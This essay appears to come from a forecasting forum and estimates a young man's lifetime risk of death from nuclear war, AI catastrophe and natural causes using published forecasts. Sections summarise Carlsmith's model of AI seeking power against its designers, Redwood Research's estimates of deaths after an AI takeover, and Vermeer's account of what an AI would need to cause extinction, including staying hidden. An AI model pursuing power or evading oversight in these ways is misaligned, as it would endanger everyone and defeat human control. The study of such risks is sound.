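Even with much lower inputs, nuclear war can outrank any single ordinary cause of death. In the 2022 calculation, no single ordinary cause had more than a 1.3% chance of killing someone over thirty years. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.39% a year, a casualty fraction of 11% is enough to exceed that. Another reader of the 2022 post put the risk of death from suicide and from vehicle accidents, the two leading causes among Americans of college age, at about 1 in 6,000 a year each. Jack_S's estimate for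 nuclear war, 0.195% a year, is 1 in 513. Even with Grilo's casualty fraction of 8%, the risk would be about 1 in 3,200. So nuclear war could plausibly be the most likely single cause of death for a young adult in a targeted country, even if its risk is far below that of all other causes combined.

### The world as a whole

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Nearly all of these deaths are natural mortality in the sense used here. A nuclear exchange with a 0.39% annual probability would cause fewer expected deaths a year even if it killed everyone on Earth. If it killed half, the expected number would be 16 million a year, about a quarter of the current total.

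The world figure is consistent with the result for the man of 23, because most people who die in a given year are much older than he is, and their deaths make up most of any total for the whole population. Using the same estimates, a health ministry that ranked causes by number of deaths would put nuclear war far below ordinary disease, while a student ranking the dangers of his next twenty years might put it first.

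### Negligible as extinction, large for one person

In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, Grilo also estimated the chance that a nuclear war would kill every human at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about six in a trillion, for a typical year between 2025 and 2050. The 0.195% from Jack_S's inputs is about 330 million times larger. Grilo and Jack_S disagree about how many people a war would kill, but most of the gap arises because the two figures are probabilities of different events.

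Grilo's figure combines two estimates. One comes from the death tolls of past wars, which he extrapolated to the size of the whole human population, and it gives 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. The other follows the steps from war to famine to extinction:

1.31% × 4.22% × 0.0001% = 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰

The 1.31% is a Metaculus forecast of the annual chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war. The 4.22% is the chance that, if this happens, the world can no longer grow enough food for everybody, even with equal sharing, no household waste and no crops fed to livestock. Grilo put that threshold at 84 million tonnes of soot and simulated a million wars to see how often they passed it. The one in a million is the chance that such a shortage wipes out humanity, which he took from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. His final answer is the geometric mean of the two estimates.

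The first two factors alone give a 0.055% annual chance, or about 1 in 1,800, of a war after which the world could not feed everyone. That would be a serious danger to anybody alive. Only the last factor makes it negligible, because that factor is the chance that such a war leaves no survivors. Whether some people survive matters very little to a person who is unlikely to be one of them.

Depending on how food is shared, a nuclear war could kill much of the population without causing extinction. In the worst war modelled by Xia and colleagues, the world would have about 1,080 kilocalories a day per person, even with no waste at home and no crops fed to animals. A body at rest needs about 1,140. Equal shares would therefore eventually starve everyone, whereas giving some people full rations of 1,911 kilocalories and the rest nothing would keep about 57% alive. Grilo counts unequal distribution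 as a reason to expect a lower risk of extinction, but a randomly chosen person would still have a 43% chance of starving.

One person's estimates can, without contradiction, rank AI above nuclear war as an extinction risk but below it as a risk to an individual's life. Grilo guesses that AI has a 0.001% chance of causing extinction in a typical year, 1.7 million times his figure for nuclear war, and he advises donors who want to prevent extinction to concentrate on AI. But his inputs on nuclear deaths imply that a person has about a 0.01% chance of dying in a nuclear war each year, ten times the risk from AI extinction.

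Several people objected to the extinction figure in the comments on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, the forum version of the analysis. One asked whether Grilo could make 170 billion independent predictions with this much confidence and be wrong only once. Grilo replied that very small probabilities can be reasonable even for complicated things, such as the chance that a person naturally grows ten metres tall. The critic answered that there are billions of humans to measure but almost no nuclear wars. The critic also pointed out that a 10% chance that the true annual risk is at least 0.001% would make the average at least 0.0001%, about 170,000 times Grilo's figure. Grilo accepted the principle but still expected his estimate to remain astronomically low.

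Another commenter questioned the one-in-a-million figure because it comes from the lifespan of a typical mammal species, which reflects ordinary conditions, while the calculation should use the risk during a global famine. Grilo replied that humans normally produce so much more food than they need that only a severe shortage would put them in the position of an ordinary species. This reply is an analogy rather than evidence about famine, and the objection seems right. Using the geometric mean also pulls the answer towards the smaller of the two estimates. Their ordinary average would be 47 times higher.

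Grilo's estimate of the risk of extinction through nuclear war is probably much too low, but this hardly affects the danger to one person. Almost all of that danger comes from wars that leave many survivors. The nuclear experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 0.12% chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2050. Grilo calculates that, as an annual rate, this is 7 million times his own estimate. Even so, it adds only about 0.004 percentage points a year to anyone's risk of death, about 2% of the 0.195% in Jack_S's model.

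Indirect effects could matter more. One commenter agreed that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but argued that it could lead to other disasters, such as a state's hidden biological weapons being released while the defences against them were in ruins. Grilo asked whether there was any evidence for this, and the published casualty models do not include such disasters. If the commenter is right, the largest wars could kill a higher share of people than those models suggest.

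### The caveat added to the 2022 post

Jack_S's estimates surprised AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, who had not expected nuclear war to be anywhere near natural mortality, let alone well ahead of it over the next twenty years. He became slightly less confident that AI outweighs every other danger to him personally, and suspected that he had got the wrong impression from discussions that considered only extinction.

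He then added a caveat to the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledging that the calculation treats nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as negligible and that this assumption is suspect. He had mistakenly relied on estimates of existential risk, although a catastrophe can endanger a person without threatening the species. For example, he found it notably more plausible that a future pandemic would kill 10% to 50% of humanity than that it would kill everyone. He wrote that the post should not serve as an argument for putting AI ahead of other global catastrophes.

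He kept his main claim, that AI is a danger to people alive today, and nothing in Jack_S's model contradicts it. The 3.7% from AI does not depend on the risk from nuclear war. The title is harder to defend, because with Jack_S's inputs, nuclear war would be his most likely reason to die young. The copy of the post on the forum LessWrong has the original title and caveats, which do not include the one about other catastrophes.

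## The chance that AI kills everyone, and when

The 3.7% risk of death from AI in the 2022 calculation is a product of three factors, summed over the years to 2052:

risk of death from AI in year t = a(t) × c × d

Here a(t) is the probability that AGI arrives in year t, c is the probability of a catastrophe if it does, and d is the share of people the catastrophe kills. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist took a(t) from Ajeya Cotra and set c to Joseph Carlsmith's 7.9%. He left out d, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, and assumed that the deaths come in the same year as AGI.

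### Cotra's dates

In her 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Cotra forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, then the year in which somebody could afford that much.

For the first part, she used comparisons with biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation all animal nervous systems performed over evolution, roughly 10⁴¹. Four others fell in between. She gave all six a weight and kept a tenth of the total weight for the possibility that none of them would be enough.

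For the second part she projected cheaper chips, more efficient algorithms and larger budgets. As the affordable computation grows, it passes more of the estimated requirements, and a(t) is the probability that it passes in a given year. Her median date was about 2050. The estimated requirements span 17 orders of magnitude, so the date depends heavily on the weights she gave them, which were her own judgement.

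In August 2022, about a month after the post that used her spreadsheet, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to 2040 and gave a 60% chance of it by 2050. One reason was that she had come to think AI would be transformative once it could automate AI research, and that kind of AI should take less computation to train.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's 2021 report, also for Open Philanthropy, divides the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives a probability for each, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.

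| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that makes plans, understands its strategic position and outperforms humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power against their designers' intentions and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
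| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all six steps gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. The 7.9% in the 2022 calculation leaves out the first step. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If his first step stays at 65%, the chance of catastrophe given such AI rises to more than 15%. Combined with Cotra's updated dates, that gives a chance of more than 9% by 2050, well over twice the 3.7%.

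Neither Cotra's nor Carlsmith's forecast quite fits the 2022 calculation. Cotra forecast transformative AI, which might not be able to seize power. Carlsmith's 7.9% covers the period up to 2070, so part of that probability falls after 2052 even if AGI arrives earlier.

### From losing power to losing lives

None of Carlsmith's six steps specifies that people die. In the fifth, humans lose control of their future, which could happen with all eight billion people still alive under AI rule. The sixth is that this loss counts as an existential catastrophe, but whether it counts as one doesn't affect how many people die. To estimate the chance of dying, we have to replace the sixth step with the share of people killed.

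*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that if AI systems seize power, the expected death toll is about 50% of the people then alive and the chance of human extinction is about 25%. An AI that controlled everything and cared nothing for humans would probably kill them as a side effect of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans. But sparing them would probably delay that growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a very faint wish to keep people alive might be enough to save them. The post puts the chance of such a wish at about 85%, then lowers the odds of survival to account for AI systems that are impatient, locked in competition or careless.

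| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that it causes extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AI that actively wants to kill people | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |

Killing people to win or keep power adds little to the chance of extinction but much more to the expected death toll. If industrial expansion has not already wiped out humanity, an expected 25% of people die this way.

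These estimates are guesses, and the post describes them as low-effort notes. One commenter who accepted the reasoning put the chance that AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10% to 15%, which implies that a takeover would probably kill nearly everyone. The commenter's main reason was that training that produced such concern would probably have prevented the takeover too.

Without the last step, Carlsmith's figures give an 8.3% chance of disempowerment if AGI arrives. Multiplying this by the 47% chance of AGI by 2052 and a 50% death toll gives a 2.0% risk of death, compared with 3.7% in the 2022 result. A 90% toll gives 3.5%. Both new figures are a little high for a thirty-year period, because Redwood Research counts extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover.

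*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and, separately, the chance that most humans die within ten years of the first powerful AI at 20%. The two numbers are close only by coincidence. In his 2023 breakdown, takeover accounted for about 11 points of the 20, and other disasters during a period of very rapid change accounted for the rest.

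### When AGI might arrive

Median forecasts now run from 2028 to 2098, and differences of definition explain much of that range.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI specialists and superforecasters who answer questions every month, uses a demanding definition of AGI. The system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

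AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016 on when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth and latest round, researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the first survey, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest. The researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, so their answers predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

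The same researchers gave 2098 as the date for automating every occupation, 56 years after their date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. The two dates ought to be close together, because machines that can do every task can also do every job. In the 2023 round the gap was 69 years, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites as an example of how much a question's wording can change the answer.

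The Metaculus community's forecasts in July 2026 were much earlier, at August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass several tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger version must pass a test of two hours of hostile questioning and assemble a model car from instructions, but it doesn't have to replace human workers.

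The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, concentrates on an earlier milestone, the "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. In November the group published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. (An intelligence explosion is a rapid cycle in which AI systems improve AI systems.) That title doesn't reflect how uncertain the forecasters are. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head, gave an 80% chance that superintelligence would arrive between 2027 and 2195, a 10% chance that it would arrive earlier and a 10% chance that it would arrive later.

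| Forecast | What has to exist | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system that passes a few set tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system that passes harder tests, including assembly | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than top professionals at nearly all mental work | 2047, if before 2100 |
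| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2098 |

A single month's median forecast is also a poor guide, because forecasters' opinions move together. Only one of the forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

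Multiplying the expert panel's probabilities by 80%, to allow for the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Interpolating between the published points gives about 48% by 2056, the end of the thirty-year horizon. This is almost the same as the 2022 calculation's 47% for its own thirty years. Someone who trusts Metaculus would put the figure far higher, perhaps at 90% or more.

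### Estimates of extinction

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters about AI and nuclear war. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI alone, *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives 3% for the experts and 0.4% for the superforecasters.

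AI Impacts asks researchers about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for 2023. By December 2024 the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

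The survey's 10%, one of the most quoted numbers in the debate, comes from a question that sets no deadline and counts disempowerment as well as extinction, so it is not a thirty-year chance of death. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

In September 2026, individual estimates of the chance of extinction reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on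 neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.4% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
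| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | About 10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |

Hubinger's figure is at least 25 times the superforecasters' and covers a much shorter period. Other well-known numbers are harder to place in the table because they don't always refer to extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not involve anyone's death. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of "p(doom)" as high as 99.99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. According to the article, some people use the term to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that month, avoided giving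 a number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The two most recent results are from November. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% had preferred a slower pace. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with growing alarm. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 AI models answered the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the researchers' latest median, but the models probably learned it from published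 polls, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, and few changed their minds after months of argument, even though there was money for persuading others. Much of the gap may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a central concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters). One commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suspected that experts willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas.

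Selection can produce large differences between groups' estimates. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean on a nearly identical question. But superforecasters are also a selected group. They are chosen for their accuracy on short-term questions, which rewards expecting things to continue as they are, and that habit could mislead them about an event with no precedent.

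The most and least worried participants gave similar answers on 45 shorter-term indicators. They disagreed about whether to reason from how AI works or from how rarely anything threatens to end the human species. In a follow-up described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, so the split was largely the same as in the tournament.

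Small probabilities are also hard to state. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people's estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the format. That is plausible, but even a far smaller effect could account for the difference between 3% and 0.4%.

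Both groups have tended to underestimate AI progress, the superforecasters more so. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The tendency continued in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

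This record is a reason to move the dates earlier, but it is much weaker evidence about c. A forecaster who was badly wrong about mathematics competitions could still be right that advanced AI will be safe. The superforecasters have since moved their dates for AGI earlier, and their median is now 2047, three years before the experts'. They and the most worried experts still disagree about what AGI would do.

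### How hard it is to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the claim that AI could not exterminate humanity by any available means. His Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, describes three of those means. Firing all of the roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and scattered. A combination of engineered pathogens might be nearly 100% lethal, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable, if AI could get factories to produce them without anyone stopping it.

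Vermeer's team concluded that to do any of this, an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help and stay hidden, and the means to keep going after society collapsed. Vermeer therefore thinks it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause extinction, and that it could not do so by accident.

That last point conflicts with the industrial route in the Redwood post, where AI kills people without aiming to. Vermeer assumes an AI using roughly present-day tools in a human world, while the Redwood post assumes one that has already taken over. His argument is good evidence against quick extinction by a moderately capable AI, but weaker evidence against extinction by one that can build its own industry.

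A catastrophe that humanity survives could still kill almost everyone. Vermeer notes that a pathogen with a lethality of 99.99% would leave more than 800,000 people alive, enough to continue the species. One person would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among them.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other side and ask what would have to go right. They find four ways for humanity to survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or a worldwide ban might. If neither does, the AI's goals might be compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable any dangerous system. Destruction requires all four to fail, so its probability is

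(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

where each s is the chance that one of the four succeeds if those before it have failed. At 50% each, the answer is 6.25%. At 10% each it is 66%, and at 90% it is one in 10,000.

Cappelen and colleagues regard the last of these as unreasonably confident, because each way of surviving has a problem. Money and talent keep flowing into AI research, a ban needs the agreement of rivals who are racing one another, AI may compete with people for resources, and oversight has to become more reliable as systems become more powerful. They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Somebody who thinks there is a 20% chance that both barriers and bans fail would need to be more than 75% confident that at least one of the other two safeguards would then work to put the risk below 5%.

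The structure shows how much confidence a low estimate requires. The numbers are only illustrative, and the 6.25% depends on the choice of four safeguards. Three safeguards at 50% each would give 12.5%, and five would give 3.1%. The result also covers a few thousand years rather than thirty, and it counts a permanent loss of autonomy as destruction.

### A risk that peaks when AGI arrives

The annual risk implied by AI forecasts varies with the deadline the question sets, whereas nuclear forecasts imply much the same annual risk for any deadline. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity was 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. These medians imply an annual risk of about 0.04% up to 2030, 0.24% over the next two decades and 0.15% after that. The superforecasters' annual figures are far lower but also rise and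 then fall.

Most of the danger falls in the years when a(t), the probability that AGI arrives in year t, is high. AGI cannot kill anyone before it exists, and if people survive its arrival, they have probably either solved the problem of control or found that there was none. If a forecaster gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving in 2032 and a 10% chance of killing everyone as soon as it arrives, their estimate implies a 1.2% risk for that year. That is about twenty times a 23-year-old British man's annual risk of dying from ordinary causes.

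The next table keeps the 10% figure and compares two schedules for AGI. The first is the expert panel's, with values interpolated between the published points. The second is invented and assumes a 60% chance of AGI within ten years, 80% within twenty and 90% within thirty. The last column spreads the second schedule's total evenly across the thirty years.

| Years from 2026 | Expert panel's schedule | Early schedule | Constant annual risk with the same total |
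|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| 30 | 4.8% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Earlier arrival of AGI quadruples the risk over ten years but less than doubles it over thirty. The total can't exceed 10%, however soon AGI comes. So for a thirty-year comparison, a reader who already thinks AGI is likely by the 2050s would gain more from better estimates of c and d than from a better estimate of when AGI will arrive.

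The deaths might lag behind the technology. If AI took power ten years after AGI arrived, only arrivals in the first twenty years would count toward the thirty-year total. The expert panel's total would drop from 4.8% to 3.3%, and the early schedule's from 9% to 8%.

Second, AGI may be more dangerous if it arrives early, as AISafetyIsNotLongtermist suspected. The best evidence that forecasters agree is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity in two scenarios. In one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the other it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

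| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts must think that fast progress is itself dangerous, because timing alone doesn't explain their answers. It could explain the fivefold difference in 2050 only if AGI by that date is at most 20% likely in the slow world, and the difference is still fivefold in 2100, after AGI has had another fifty years to arrive there. Their written reasons confirm this, as both optimists and pessimists argued that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

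### Disasters that leave survivors

Most AI disasters would not kill everyone, and the small ones hardly matter to a calculation of personal risk. The median expert in the May and June survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Fifty deaths are about one in 160 million people. A much worse threshold appears in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, where more than 270 experts put the chance of over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, within five years at 10% unless safeguards improve, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. If every such disaster killed exactly a million people, the average person's risk would be about 1 in 400,000 a year. (The study is apparently the one published as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose participants came mostly from universities and other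 research organisations. Only nine worked at a leading AI company.)

The extinction estimate alone leaves out a substantial part of the risk to an average person, because AI could also kill many people without killing everyone. The 2022 experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, including a 3% chance of extinction. The other 9 percentage points cover disasters that kill anything from a tenth of humanity to nearly everyone, so they add between 0.9 and 9 points to an average person's risk, for a total between 3.9% and 12%. The same method gives a total between about 0.6% and 2% for the superforecasters' estimates.

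Some of these disasters would overlap with other causes, for instance if AI started a nuclear war. Others would be failed takeover attempts. Carlsmith's steps imply a 21% chance, if the technology becomes feasible, that AI systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. In 60% of those cases, humans stop them before losing control for good. The chance of a disaster that people contain is therefore 12.5%, compared with 8.3% for one they don't. His report doesn't estimate how many people would die in a contained disaster.

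A successful AI takeover might leave many people alive. On Redwood's figures, the expected death toll from a takeover is 50% of people. Extinction accounts for 25 percentage points of that, and nearly all the rest comes from the three in four takeovers that humanity survives, in which about 35% of people die.

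## From probability of death to life-years lost

*Life-years lost* means a person's remaining life expectancy without a risk minus their remaining life expectancy with it. Unlike a thirty-year probability of death, it gives more weight to deaths at younger ages.

At the death rates in the official British table for 2021 to 2023, a man of 23 has about 56.4 years left on average. Adding the nuclear risk from Jack_S's reply, 0.195% a year for thirty years, lowers this by 2.4 years, to about 54.0. That loss is an average over many men, most of whom lose nothing, while about one in eighteen dies in a nuclear war and loses several decades.

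### Adding up the lost years

One way to calculate the loss is to compare the chance of being alive in each future year with and without the risk, and add up the gaps. A second way gives the same total and makes it easier to see where the loss comes from:

L = S(1) × h(1) × e(1) + S(2) × h(2) × e(2) + …

As before, S(t) is the chance of being alive at the start of year t. The hazard of the cause in that year is h(t), and e(t) is the number of years the person would otherwise have had left.

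The two methods agree, as a comparison of two identical groups of 100,000 men shows. One group faces the added risk and the other does not, so they differ only in the men the risk kills. Each man killed in year t would have lived another e(t) years on average, so adding up the years each victim loses gives the same total as adding up the yearly differences in the number of men alive.

S(t) must include the added risk, as with any competing risks, but e(t) must exclude it. Otherwise the years lost by a man who dies in a war in 2030 would be reduced by the chance that he would have died in a war in 2040, and the total loss would be too small.

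The table works through four of the thirty years for Jack_S's nuclear risk.

| Age | Chance of being alive | Nuclear risk that year | Years otherwise left | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 100% | 0.195% | 56.4 | 0.11 |
| 33 | 97% | 0.195% | 46.8 | 0.09 |
| 43 | 94% | 0.195% | 37.4 | 0.07 |
| 52 | 90% | 0.195% | 29.3 | 0.05 |

Adding up the expected losses from all thirty years gives the 2.4 life-years. The annual risk is constant, but the first year contributes twice as much to the total as the last, mainly because a younger man has more years to lose.

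The formula assumes that the victims would otherwise have had an average life expectancy for their age. This is reasonable for extinction, which kills everybody, but less so for a famine, which would probably kill the sick first. Many of them would have had fewer years left anyway.

### What natural mortality replaces

The risks from nuclear war and AI are added to those in the life table, so the table gives life expectancy without them. It can't give life expectancy without natural mortality, because it is calculated from natural deaths. A person with no natural mortality and no other risk of death would live forever, so the loss from natural mortality would be infinite. A finite estimate requires a *counterfactual*, a stated alternative to what actually happens.

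| Counterfactual for a British man of 23 | Remaining life expectancy | Years lost to natural mortality |
|---|---|---|
| No natural deaths for thirty years, then the table resumes at 53 | 58.4 | 2.0 |
| No natural deaths or ageing for thirty years, then the table resumes at 23 | 86.4 | 30 |
| His death rate stays at its present level for life | About 1,700 | About 1,700 |
| No natural deaths ever | Infinite | Infinite |

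The first row fits a thirty-year comparison best, since it removes only the deaths included in the thirty-year probability. Without those deaths, he is certain to reach 53, when his remaining life expectancy in the table is 28.4 years. This assumption is still artificial, because a man who would have died of cancer at 50 instead reaches 53 with an average life expectancy, as if he had been cured.

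The second and third rows instead show how much he would gain if medicine could stop ageing. They matter later because some people expect AI to do that.

### Three causes of death for a man of 23

To treat the three causes alike, the next table starts from the 58.4 years in the first row and adds each cause alone. The AI figure is the 3.7% from the 2022 calculation, spread evenly over the thirty years. (The dates that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives for AGI would also spread the risk fairly evenly.)

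| Cause | Chance of death within thirty years | Years lost before 53 | Years lost over a whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5.7% | 0.86 | 2.5 |
| Natural mortality | 5.2% | 0.52 | 2.0 |
| AI | 3.7% | 0.56 | 1.6 |

The whole-life figure is the years lost before 53 plus the chance of death multiplied by 28.4, because everyone who dies within the thirty years also misses the years after 53. For nuclear war, that is 0.86 + 5.7% × 28.4.

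Including natural mortality during the thirty years reduces the expected loss from nuclear war from 2.5 to 2.4 life-years, and from AI extinction from 1.6 to 1.5. The combined loss is 3.8 life-years rather than 3.9, because a person killed by one cannot later be killed by the other.

Nuclear war is only slightly more likely than natural mortality to kill him before 53, but it accounts for 65% more expected years lost before that age. Victims of the war die about halfway through the period on average and lose 15 of the thirty years, while people who die naturally before 53 die at about 43 on average and lose ten.

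AI is much less likely than natural causes to kill him, yet it accounts for slightly more of the expected loss of years before age 53. Over his whole life, natural mortality accounts for the larger loss.

The whole-life figures are the better guide for anyone who values life after 53. The timing of death also matters less in these figures, because even a man who dies at 52 loses about three decades. A man who dies in the war loses an average of about 44 years, and one who dies naturally loses about 38, only 14% fewer.

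Timing can still matter when a risk is concentrated in a few years. Suppose the whole 3.7% risk from AI comes at one moment.

| When the 3.7% risk comes | Years lost before 53 | Years lost over a whole life |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 0.93 | 2.0 |
| Evenly over thirty years | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| In 25 years | 0.19 | 1.2 |

If the AI risk comes in five years, he loses as many expected life-years to AI as to natural mortality, although natural mortality is 1.4 times as likely to kill him by 53. If the probability of AI extinction were 4%, he would lose more to AI. Someone who expects AGI around 2031 therefore has more reason to worry about a given probability of death from AI than someone who expects it around 2051.

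For a man of 65, the same constant AI risk shortens expected life by only about a quarter of a year. Thirty years without natural deaths would add about 14 years to his life expectancy, compared with two for the man of 23.

### If AI could also end ageing

All these figures assume that a man not killed by AI or nuclear war has an ordinary lifespan. In 2023 another pseudonymous forum writer, born in 2001 and living in the United States, published *Immortality or death by AGI*, a model in which AGI can also make people live far longer.

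The model simulates many possible futures. In each, the writer faces the death rates in an American life table until AGI arrives. The arrival date is drawn from a distribution based on Metaculus forecasts, with a median of 2034. AGI may then kill everyone. If people survive, there is an 80% chance that they eventually use AGI to solve ageing, which takes five years on average.

| Outcome for the writer | Probability |
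|---|---|
| Dies before AGI arrives | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves ageing | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before the solution | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% |

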